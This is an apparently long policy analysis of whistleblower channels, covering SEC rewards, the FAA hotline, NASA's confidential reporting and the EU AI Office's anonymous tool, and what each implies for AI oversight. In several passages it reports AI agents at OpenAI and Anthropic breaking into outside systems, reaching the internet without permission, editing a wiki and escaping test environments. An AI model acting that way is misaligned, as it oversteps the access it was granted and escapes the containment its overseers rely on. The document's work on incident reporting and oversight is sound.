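Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, compared US enforcement actions over false financial reporting that involved a whistleblower with those that did not. They combined government records of employees' allegations with a list of federal actions. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and employees paid larger penalties, executives went to prison for longer and regulators began proceedings sooner.

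Tips may well have caused some of this, since an insider can show investigators which documents to request. But the worst frauds are likely to attract both whistleblowers and heavy penalties. The researchers could adjust for measurable features of each case, such as company size, but not for everything that only insiders saw. The finding about speed is perhaps the most relevant to AI, where a regulator may have only weeks to act.

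Jaron Wilde, one of the same researchers, studied what companies do afterwards in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017). He used complaints to the Labor Department from employees who alleged retaliation for reporting misconduct. Companies that faced an allegation later had fewer accounting irregularities and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies. Part of the improvement might have happened anyway, because employees tend to complain when things are unusually bad. The employers in this study also knew who had complained. An anonymous tip that a regulator investigates quietly may not change a company's behaviour until the regulator contacts it.

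### Do rewards attract weak claims?

A reward encourages tips from people with real information, but also from people without it. The best evidence on which effect is larger comes from the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the proceeds. The government can join suits it finds convincing.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The government is a major customer in healthcare, and suits that pay whistleblowers a share of the money recovered are common there. The paper found no evidence that the stronger incentives led to more frivolous suits. Healthcare also differs from other industries in many other ways, so money may not explain the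 whole gap.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by comparing False Claims Act suits under stronger and weaker financial incentives. With stronger incentives, people filed more suits and the government investigated them for longer. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share settled. If the extra money had mainly attracted weak claims, these shares should have fallen. The stronger incentives seem to have increased true reports by at least as large a proportion as false ones, so each report was at least as credible as under weaker incentives.

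Later work suggests that rewards also deter fraud. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that already faced similar state laws before 2010 with companies for which the federal rewards were new. Accounting fraud fell more in the second group. However, the Dodd-Frank Act also strengthened protection from retaliation, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the rewards.

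Advocates of rewards often warn that fewer awards will mean fewer people speaking up. Sadoudi (2026), then an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, makes this prediction in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, citing a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that rewards increase the amount of credible information. The prediction is reasonable, but the SEC's figures do not yet support it, since tips from ordinary senders rose by about a third in the year that awards fell by three quarters. People may take time to notice that awards have become rarer, and other things affect how often they report.

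None of these studies tested rewards for anonymous tips. Somebody who sues under the False Claims Act has to find a lawyer, file a detailed complaint and eventually attach their name to it. That takes much more effort than filling in a web form, which is easy enough that two people sent the SEC 26,000 tips. The research therefore supports combining rewards with a filter such as the SEC's lawyer requirement. It does not show that an AI oversight body would get the same results by offering money for tips sent to an open inbox.

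### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They asked the SEC to inspect all such agreements and to fine OpenAI for each improper one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure paperwork.

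The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids anyone from acting to stop a person from contacting the SEC, so the whistleblowers did not have to show that OpenAI had misled investors or that its models were dangerous. The SEC was actively enforcing the rule at the time. According to Carlton Fields, it brought 11 cases against people and companies for impeding whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year, and one of them ended in a record $18 million fine. The SEC does not normally comment on investigations, so its silence does not show that it did nothing about OpenAI.

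This was close to an ideal subject for an anonymous tip. The evidence was the wording of a contract, which an official could compare with the company's own copy without needing to know who had sent it or whether they were trustworthy. The anonymity set was probably large too, since companies usually give many employees the same standard terms, although a signed copy would identify the employee. Few technical safety concerns have both advantages. The engineer's claim that nobody ran a test depends on records inside the company, and perhaps six people know about it.

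### Where securities law stops

The complaint concerned obstacles to reporting, which the SEC can remove without any authority over AI safety. But the SEC can act on a safety problem itself only if it involves a possible violation of securities law, so the engineer's tip needs a connection to investors.

In the example she has one, because her company's annual report contained a false statement, but the SEC would generally have to show that the statement was material, meaning a reasonable investor would have considered it important. The company could argue that investors care about revenue and major accidents, and that one late test of an unreleased model would not have affected anyone's decision to buy shares. That argument would be weaker if the company had promoted its testing to investors as a reason to trust it.

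Without the false statement, the tip might have no basis in securities law. A company that never promised to run the test has not lied about it. A company that tells investors its models may escape human control has disclosed the risk, however alarming, and can carry on. Private companies can also commit securities fraud when they raise money, but they publish far less for an official to compare with a tip.

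The SEC defines a whistleblower as someone who reports a possible violation of securities law. An engineer who writes only that a model is dangerous may not qualify, and could then get neither an award nor Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation. A good lawyer would therefore look for a misleading statement to investors and build the tip around it. This might get the tip through triage, but the resulting investigation would be about what the company told its shareholders. The SEC could fine the company for a false statement without stopping it from running the model.

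A reward based on a percentage of sanctions also wouldn't work well for many safety concerns, because it is worth most when a violation has already produced large illegal profits or losses. The most valuable AI tip might let a regulator prevent an accident, and then there might be no fine to share. An AI oversight body that wanted lawyers to screen its anonymous tips would need to pay for that work another way, such as through fixed awards or funding for independent legal advice.

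The SEC may refer a tip outside its remit to another agency. That helps the engineer only if some other agency has the power to ask about the test.

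## Aviation: the FAA's complaint office and NASA's confidential reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, can look into a skipped safety inspection even if no one misled an investor. Aviation workers have two ways to give it information. They can complain to an office inside the agency that an airline, a manufacturer or the FAA itself broke safety rules. Or they can report a hazard or a mistake, often their own, to NASA, the US space agency, which removes their names before sharing the report with anyone else.

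### Complaining to the regulator

The FAA's Office of Audit and Evaluation runs a hotline that the FAA says is open to its own employees, the aviation community and the public. The same office handles safety complaints under AIR21, a law passed in 2000. Schweller (2025), in *Report Details FAA's “Overwhelmed System” for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*, explains that AIR21 forbids airlines and aircraft manufacturers to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates the alleged retaliation, while the FAA investigates the safety problem. Since 2024 the FAA has also been able to fine companies that retaliate, but unlike the SEC, it pays no rewards.

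The FAA's hotline order (2022) sorts senders by who may know their names. The FAA keeps no identifying details of anonymous senders and gives them no feedback. Confidential senders can share their names with the investigators or only with the hotline analyst. If only the analyst has the name, the analyst relays questions and answers between the investigators and the sender. This is part of what a lawyer does for an anonymous SEC source, but the analyst works for the regulator and does not vouch for anything.

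The analyst decides whether a report falls under the office's responsibilities and contains enough detail to investigate. The analyst can ask a confidential sender for missing details, but a report without contact details has to be complete when it arrives. Reports that qualify go to the part of the FAA responsible for the subject, which assigns an office to investigate them. The findings are normally due within 45 business days, or 90 for medical matters and 180 for suspected unapproved parts.

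The investigators must respond to every allegation and list any corrective action for those "substantiated in full or in part". The sender receives the findings and instructions for appealing, unless she is anonymous. If an anonymous mechanic's tip sent inspectors to the wrong aircraft, the FAA would not tell her, so she could not correct the mistake.

If a caller to the hotline thinks a safety problem cannot wait until the next working day, the FAA's operations centre connects them to an air safety investigator at any hour. An AI oversight body would have needed a similar emergency procedure to use a tip in the six days between OpenAI's July alert and the break-in at Hugging Face.

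The quality of the office's results is hard to judge because it depends on other parts of the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the Department of Transportation and its agencies, found that the FAA office's own investigative practices met professional standards. But the FAA office's reviewers had not kept records of how they checked the investigations they handed to other branches, so the office could not show that those checks were consistent or of good quality. The FAA agreed to all four of the auditors' recommendations.

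A sender without inside knowledge can still give precise details, because some are public. In its instructions to inspectors, the FAA allows local offices to ask for an exemption from the usual handling if they receive many anonymous or unsubstantiated complaints about low-flying aircraft. These complaints may include an aircraft's registration, but anyone can get that from a flight-tracking website. An official reading a tip about an AI company would need to know which details were already public.

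Some well-placed sources avoid the FAA. Malone's *Most complaints against Boeing, FAA go nowhere, frustrating whistleblowers* describes Santiago Paredes, a former quality inspector at Spirit AeroSystems, which builds fuselages for Boeing. Paredes distrusted the FAA's system and gave his information to federal investigators as an unnamed witness in a shareholder lawsuit. A lawyer who represents whistleblowers told Malone that he advises everyone to stay away from the FAA's program. In 2022 an FAA employee also reported misuse of the hotline's password and of confidential information about complainants. The resulting investigation led to recommendations for two branches of the agency.

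### What "no violation found" means

Malone, a reporter at The Seattle Times, analysed the FAA's reports to Congress on 728 aircraft safety complaints from 2020 to 2023. The FAA found a violation in about 8.5% of them, or roughly 62. It dismissed nearly four in ten before any fact-finding, and found a violation in about 14% of the rest.

An FAA spokesman told Malone that the agency dismisses complaints that contain too little information. He said it also dismisses a complaint if it does not believe that the complaint put the sender's job at risk, because the complaint then does not qualify as a whistleblower claim. After the article appeared, the FAA replied that it investigates more complaints than the article claimed and that its office is more independent than the article suggested, according to Walsh's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*.

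The violation rate depends heavily on which complaints we count. The FAA's *Annual Report to Congress* (2023) covers 154 safety disclosures from fiscal 2022. The FAA investigated 70 of them. By the time of the report, it had found a violation in 15 and no violation in 22, and nearly all the other investigations were unfinished. The FAA had thus found violations in 10% of all disclosures, 21% of those it investigated and 41% of those in which it had reached a finding either way.

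The FAA records a violation when it establishes that someone broke a regulation, order or standard. A complaint can be accurate without meeting that test, so none of these percentages is the share of complaints that were true. In one case from fiscal 2022, a flight attendant said her employer had suspended her without pay for filing a report about fatigue. The FAA found no violation, but she may still have been right about the suspension and the reason for it. A hazard can also be real without breaking any rule, as the skipped test in the AI example might be.

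Duplicates distort the figures too. If three mechanics separately report the same cracked part, the FAA might record one violation and dismiss the other two complaints, although all three mechanics were right. Duplicates can also inflate the number of violations. Four of the 15 violations in fiscal 2022 came from FAA employees who made the same allegation about the agency's oversight of one airline, which a letter from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel identifies as Southwest. FAA officials had let the airline report only errors above 1,500 pounds in its aircraft weight records, contrary to the agency's own guidance. Southwest agreed to pay $200,000, with another $3.72 million deferred while it corrected the problem.

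These figures are also a poor guide to anonymous tips. More than half of the 70 investigated disclosures came from people who said their employer had fired, suspended or otherwise punished them. These people generally have first-hand knowledge and a grievance, and their employers already know who they are. Anonymous senders are more likely to use the hotline, which led to more than 5,500 referrals to other FAA offices in the same year. The annual report does not give the outcomes of those referrals.

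More recent official figures are hard to find. In mid-2026, the FAA's list of *Reports to Congress* included no whistleblower report for any year after fiscal 2023.

### The medical-certification backlog

The FAA sometimes fixes a problem after rejecting the complaint about it. Dr Brett Wyrick, the Deputy Federal Air Surgeon, worked in the FAA office that decides whether pilots and air traffic controllers are medically fit. In 2023 he told the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that receives disclosures from federal employees, that his office had too few doctors. The Office of Special Counsel's *Request for Investigation* (2024) referred four allegations to the Transportation Secretary, whose department was legally required to investigate them. The department assigned the investigation to the FAA.

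Private doctors examine pilots and issue most medical certificates. A computer program then checks for anomalies, and the FAA generally has 60 days to reverse a certificate or ask the pilot for more information. If it does neither, it must take legal action to withdraw the certificate. Wyrick said the shortage of doctors was causing the FAA to miss this deadline.

FAA investigators interviewed Wyrick, six medical office employees and two managers. The FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) marked all four allegations "Not Substantiated".

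| Allegation | Why the FAA rejected it | What the FAA acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Late reviews let about 1,200 pilots hold certificates for which they might not qualify | Few certificates needed a doctor's review, and unfit pilots must not fly | It referred 479 certificates to its lawyers in 2023 for possible revocation |
| Delays deter pilots from disclosing illnesses | It had no data showing this | Pilots would have to admit breaking the rules to provide such data |
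| The backlog may worsen the shortage of controllers | Nobody can work as a controller without clearance, so delays were not dangerous | Clearance took an average of 133 days |
| Leaders had offered no incentives to recruit doctors | It found no evidence of this or of gross mismanagement | It had filled 52 of its 68 authorised posts in October 2023 |

Some of these reasons do not address the allegation. Wyrick had said that slow clearance might leave too few controllers, which could happen even though uncleared candidates could not work. The second allegation is almost impossible to prove by the FAA's standard, because the only people with the evidence are pilots who have hidden an illness from the FAA.

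The report also gave a misleading picture of how busy the doctors were. It calculated that each of 30 medical officers had to review about one flagged certificate a month. After the Office of Special Counsel asked for clarification, the FAA's *Supplemental Information* (2026) corrected an undercount of these certificates. More importantly, it disclosed that medical officers had also reviewed 29,750 examinations in fiscal 2023 in which a private doctor had left the decision to the FAA. That is almost 1,000 for each of the 30 officers. These cases took an average of 152 days.

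Wyrick's figure of 1,200 pilots remains doubtful. The original request described it as the number of pending enforcement actions, but the FAA says Wyrick told its investigators that it came from the certificates the computer had flagged. In its closing letter to the President, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2026) did not endorse the figure, but it rejected the FAA's conclusion that there was no safety risk. It also noted Wyrick's point that the FAA had not disputed that hundreds of pilots who might not have been medically qualified were flying.

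The letter credits the disclosure with increasing the number of medical officers from 52 to 78, though in February 2026 the FAA had 72 in post and was still hiring the last six. According to Government Executive's *FAA surges medical staff after whistleblower alleges issues with certifying pilots* (2026), the hiring effort began under the Biden administration and continued under President Trump, and these doctors were exempt from the federal hiring freeze. The disclosure probably helped, since the FAA advertised for more doctors four months after receiving the request. But applications for medical certificates were already rising, and the FAA already knew it had vacancies. In comments published by the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, Wyrick gave much of the credit to new leaders. He reported a 96% fall in the number of cases waiting more than 180 days.

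Official accounts differ on whether this disclosure was substantiated. The FAA rejected all four of Wyrick's allegations. But when the Office of Special Counsel gave him an award in July 2026, its announcement, *OSC Recognizes FAA Whistleblower with Outstanding Public Servant Award* (2026), said the FAA's investigation had confirmed his allegations. A substantiation rate based on the FAA's findings would count the case as unsubstantiated, despite the 26 extra doctors.

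Wyrick agreed to let the Office of Special Counsel give the FAA his name, and investigators interviewed him several times. An anonymous source could have supplied the same staffing and processing figures, which the FAA could check against its own records, but would have needed a two-way mailbox to explain where the 1,200 figure came from. The most revealing number, the 29,750 examinations, came out because a second agency read the FAA's report critically and asked for more, which it could also have done if the source had been anonymous.

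### Why NASA runs the other system

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

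The FAA set up a reporting program in May 1975, and NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the US pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's explanation that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the program. A pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude has good reason not to tell the agency that can suspend her licence. The FAA therefore pays for the system and offers some immunity to people who file reports, while NASA collects and reads the reports.

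NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. The reporter gives her name and address on an identification strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read the report within five working days to look for urgent hazards and decide how much further work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clarify what happened. They also group reports about the same event. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof that she filed, removes all identifying details from its records and destroys the original report.

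A report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. NASA can question the reporter while the event is fresh. Once it has destroyed her details, nobody can leak them or obtain them from NASA, but nobody can ask her a new question a year later either. NASA also doesn't verify reports, and it warns users of the *ASRS Database Online* about this.

The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

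- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

NASA also warns that confidentiality does not cover accidents or criminal activity. It sends reports of either to the responsible agency with the reporter's name attached. A mechanic who deliberately skipped an inspection would get no immunity. The waiver applies only to FAA penalties, so it would not by itself stop an airline from disciplining an employee for a mistake it had discovered.

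### From reports to alerts

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023 and has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. It says it now generally gets over 10,000 a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. Just over half of the February reports came from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports.

NASA cannot fix hazards itself, so it sends each alert to an organisation that can. In 2023 it warned the FAA about a holding pattern, the path that aircraft fly while waiting to proceed. The published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern. An FAA official confirmed the discrepancy, told the control centre in Chicago and said the agency should have the charts corrected by 5 October. The official could confirm the problem by comparing the two charts, so it did not matter who had noticed it.

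Other warnings had less effect. For years, pilots wrote to NASA about helicopters flying too close to airliners near Reagan National Airport in Washington. ABC News found a 2015 report of a near miss and another report in which a captain called the airport "probably the most dangerous airport in the United States". On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. The FAA had also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers. The FAA told ABC News that NASA's reports are one of many sources it uses to identify risks.

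In this case, people reported the hazard and the reporting system preserved their warnings, but NASA could not make the FAA act on them. Separating the two agencies makes pilots more willing to report hazards, but it also means the people who read the reports cannot order changes.

### Why reports cannot show how common a hazard is

The number of voluntary reports depends on how many events occur and how often people choose to report them. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 10% of them, then make 600 the next year and report 20%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 120, even though the number of errors falls by 40%.

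It can be hard to tell why the number of reports has fallen. AIN (2025) reports that submissions to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation thought that flying might have become safer or that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the earlier numbers, but it also warned that employees might be reporting less. NASA's total fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded so many flights.

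The promise of immunity also affects which events people report. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to qualify for the FAA's waiver. They have most reason to do this when they think the FAA has noticed their mistake. The reports therefore probably underrepresent errors that nobody else saw, which are the ones a regulator most needs insiders to reveal.

To estimate how common a hazard is, investigators need a consistent definition of an event and a count of the times it could have happened. The NTSB had both after the Washington collision. GPB reports that the board identified 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, a period with 944,179 commercial operations. That is about 16 events per 1,000 operations. In 85 cases, or about nine per 100,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet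 apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

By contrast, the FAA's database of near-collisions held about 8,700 reports from the whole country. Pilots submit these when they judge that there was a risk of collision (KNPR, 2025). This definition is much narrower than the NTSB's, so the two totals are not directly comparable. According to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's data also came from a voluntary safety reporting system, and the FAA could have used it at any time (FlightGlobal). The investigators could calculate a rate because they applied fixed distances and knew the total number of flights.

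An AI oversight body would have the same difficulty. If one developer's staff filed fifty reports of agents reaching the internet without permission, the developer might have poor controls, or its staff might be unusually willing to report. To tell which, the body would need to know how many training and test runs each developer had done and how closely it had monitored them.

### What an AI version would need

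According to OpenAI, its staff noticed the first signs of trouble in May 2026 but did not fully understand them. NASA tells people to file a report when in doubt, and a similar body for AI might have collected the observation without anyone having to accuse the company. If it had also received similar reports from Anthropic, whose models have also broken into outside systems, it might have recognised a problem that neither company could see alone. Nobody made that kind of connection before the TWA crash.

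Employees would have to trust the body not to punish them, and developers would have to trust it with technical secrets. A safety institute without enforcement powers would resemble NASA more than a regulator that fines companies would. The body would need analysts who understood model training well enough to ask useful questions on the phone. It would also need secure funding, since people may stop reporting to a body they expect to close. AOPA mentions that some people worried about cuts to NASA's system in 2025, although officials called the review that prompted the concern routine.

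Immunity would be harder to copy. The FAA can reward pilots for reporting by agreeing not to suspend their licences, but AI engineers do not need a licence and are more likely to fear their employer. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information has probably added to that fear. Developers would have to promise not to punish employees for reporting to the body, or a law would have to forbid such punishment. A regulator could also waive penalties for a company's inadvertent violations if staff reported them promptly. This would give the company a reason to encourage reporting, but perhaps also to insist on approving each report first.

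The system would need a steady flow of minor incidents. NASA's analysts can compare thousands of reports a month and pick out the few dozen that warrant an alert. Developers may have plenty of comparable events, such as a monitor left off by mistake or an agent that got around a restriction, but outsiders do not know how many. The body would have to tell staff which events to report, or some would send every software fault and others would report only disasters.

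Removing identifying details protects a reporter only if many other people could have written the same report. Airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports with NASA in February 2026. Once NASA removes the identifying details, many crews could have written a typical report about a misunderstood clearance. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and the people who could have reported an incident at one of them might number six. To protect the reporter, an analyst might have to remove the company, the model and the date, leaving too little for anyone to investigate.

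The body could get around this by sending the same alert to every developer. It might ask them all to check whether agents in training can write to shared servers, without revealing that anyone had reported such a case. Each developer could then test its own systems. Most would not know where the report came from, though the company where the case occurred might still guess. This would work best for faults that developers want to fix once they know about them.

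A system like NASA's, which removes company names from reports, would not work for the skipped-test tip. The engineer is accusing her company of breaking a promise, and an official cannot act on the accusation without knowing which company it is. She needs a complaint office with the power to demand the test log.

If AI oversight had both channels, someone would have to decide which events were too serious for the confidential one. NASA's confidential channel excludes accidents and crimes, which are fairly easy to recognise in aviation. It is less obvious whether an AI agent that escapes its test environment and does no known damage has caused an accident. Passing such reports to the regulator with names attached might discourage staff from sending them, but keeping them confidential might prevent the regulator from learning which company to investigate until another escape caused damage.

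## The European AI Office's anonymous inbox

The European AI Office can receive anonymous tips and demand companies' records. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models. The Office opened its anonymous inbox, the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, on 24 November 2025, but could not compel developers to answer its questions until 2 August 2026.

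AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel to specialise in AI. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, advised the Office on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

### Who may write, and about what

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, or to a company whose AI systems the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Staff at an outside evaluator such as Irregular, which identified one of the OpenAI incidents, should therefore qualify.

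Senders can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The Commission also invites reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so the engineer in the skipped-test case can write in without knowing whether her company broke the law.

A sender can attach documents and write in any official EU language. According to the European Commission, the tool's secure inbox lets senders follow their report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous. AIWI says that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the sender's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties.

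The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done. Staff could act faster on an urgent report, but the fourteen-day limit amounts to almost three weeks, which is too long for an emergency such as OpenAI's July alert.

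CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* compares the tool with the Office's two other channels, both of which require a name.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the company | Breaches of the AI Act and other dangerous practices | Yes |
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
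| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | The rules for general-purpose models | No |

The European Commission tells people not to use the Complaint Tool to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 of the Act. Those articles contain the main duties of general-purpose model developers, including the duty to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models. An outsider who thinks a developer has neglected that duty therefore has no form to fill in. The researchers who found the edits by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki, for example, could not have used the tool to allege that OpenAI had assessed its model's risks badly. They could still have written a letter or, as they did, published their findings.

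Restricting the anonymous channel to insiders should keep out some of the guesswork and gossip that an open inbox attracts. However, to check whether an anonymous sender is an insider, the Office has to ask questions whose answers might help identify her.

### Who runs the server, and how many people have used it

The tool runs on a commercial reporting system rather than a Commission website. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the tool's address in its notice *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, and the address belongs to Integrity Line, a system sold by the German company EQS. *EU Whistleblower Tool Boosts AI Act Enforcement*, a post on the blog of the training company AI CERTS, says that EQS hosts the tool on Microsoft's cloud servers in the EU, encrypts the data and shields senders' IP addresses. The blog is a weak source for security claims. It also reports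 that civil society groups have asked for the full security audits, which would let outside experts check these claims.

In its introduction to the tool, the Commission promises strict confidentiality and documented internal procedures, but it does not list what the server records about a visitor. A careful sender would check the tool's privacy notice for this before writing anything.

According to AI CERTS, the Commission had published no figures on the tool's use by early 2026. For comparison, the blog reports that the Commission's other anonymous channels received 20 reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, and have received about 100 messages a year about competition law since 2017. If the AI tool attracts 100 reports a year, its three staff will receive about two a week and can read each one closely. The SEC's 27,000 tips a year would be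 a poor guide to the workload, because the SEC pays rewards and accepts tips about any company in its markets.

### What the law promises a source

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act. A directive takes effect through national law, so an employee who suffers retaliation would normally rely on the courts of the country where she works. The Directive also protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, as Koivula and Koch explain in a guide for AI whistleblowers.

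This protection has applied to AI Act reports since 2 August 2026. Before then, sources had to rely mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality. Pingen notes, however, that existing law already covered some reports involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argues that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive therefore covered it from the start. That argument could still matter to anyone who used the tool in its first eight months.

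The dates also limit what the tool could have done about OpenAI's incidents. An employee who saw agents reaching the internet in late May 2026 could have reported it anonymously to Brussels, but the Office could not yet have forced OpenAI to answer, and the employee would have had no automatic protection.

A source can be protected even if her information turns out to be wrong, but Article 6 of the Directive requires that she had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported it, that it was true and concerned a breach the Directive covers. The article also protects anonymous sources who are later identified and suffer retaliation, and it treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority.

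Suppose the engineer works in Dublin, and her company finds out that she sent the tip and dismisses her. If she shows a court that she made the report and then lost her job, Article 21 requires the court to presume that the dismissal was retaliation. The company must then prove that it had other, justified grounds. It might say that she mishandled sensitive information, as OpenAI said of its three researchers. But the Directive also generally protects a source from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed that she had to share the information to reveal a breach.

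She has to prove that the report was hers, which is harder because she made it anonymously. She should keep the login details for her mailbox, since they may be her best evidence.

The Office accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. If the engineer writes that a model is dangerous but has no reason to think the company has broken EU law, she may get only confidentiality from the Office. The skipped test is a borderline case because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers testing. The Commission argues that it sometimes does, which should help her show that her belief was reasonable.

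### Later amendments

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before these provisions took effect, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley describes the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices, and clarifications and simplifications. Whistleblower protection is not on that list, and the August date seems unchanged. However, a company that does not meet the delayed requirements is not in breach of them until the new deadlines.

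CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments also gave the Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A tip about a developer's chatbot or coding agent should therefore go to the Office, and the sender doesn't have to work out which national authority should receive it.

### Staff outside the EU

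Employees in California can use the tool, since the Office supervises any general-purpose model on the EU market. But Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that the Office cannot protect them from retaliation. AIWI says the Directive protects people whose employment contracts fall under EU law.

Most leading frontier developers are American, so many of the people with the most useful information would get no protection from the Directive. They have to rely on the Office to keep their identity secret, or stay anonymous even to the Office. AIWI suggests that some could gain protection in the United States by reporting separately to the SEC, if their company has misled its shareholders.

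Foreign staff still have reasons to write to the AI Office. It employs AI specialists and can compel companies to answer its questions, which no American safety institute can do. Foreigners have also used American channels. According to AIWI, about 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

### The powers the Office gained in August 2026

The Office normally begins with a written request for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that companies are legally required to answer a formal request. If a company ignores it, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. It can also evaluate a model itself or tell the company to take specific measures.

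Fines are the last resort. Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026) reports a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of annual global revenue, whichever is higher, and adds that regulators can restrict a risky model's availability. The 3% limit applies to any company with annual global revenue above €500 million.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a tip revealed that a company had falsely told the Office it had run a test, the Office might be able to fine the company for that answer even if skipping the test broke no rule.

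The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests about security, outside evaluators' access and the monitoring of models after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that Virkkunen later said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

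The Office has less experience evaluating models. In November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* was still seeking experts' advice on how to conduct one type of evaluation of the riskiest models.

### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information from both companies and was assessing their replies.

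The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models prompted the plans. Both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a tip. The Office might have received one without saying so, but it did not need one to learn of incidents that both companies had made public. Its independent scientific advisers warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. The inbox could be more useful for learning about those.

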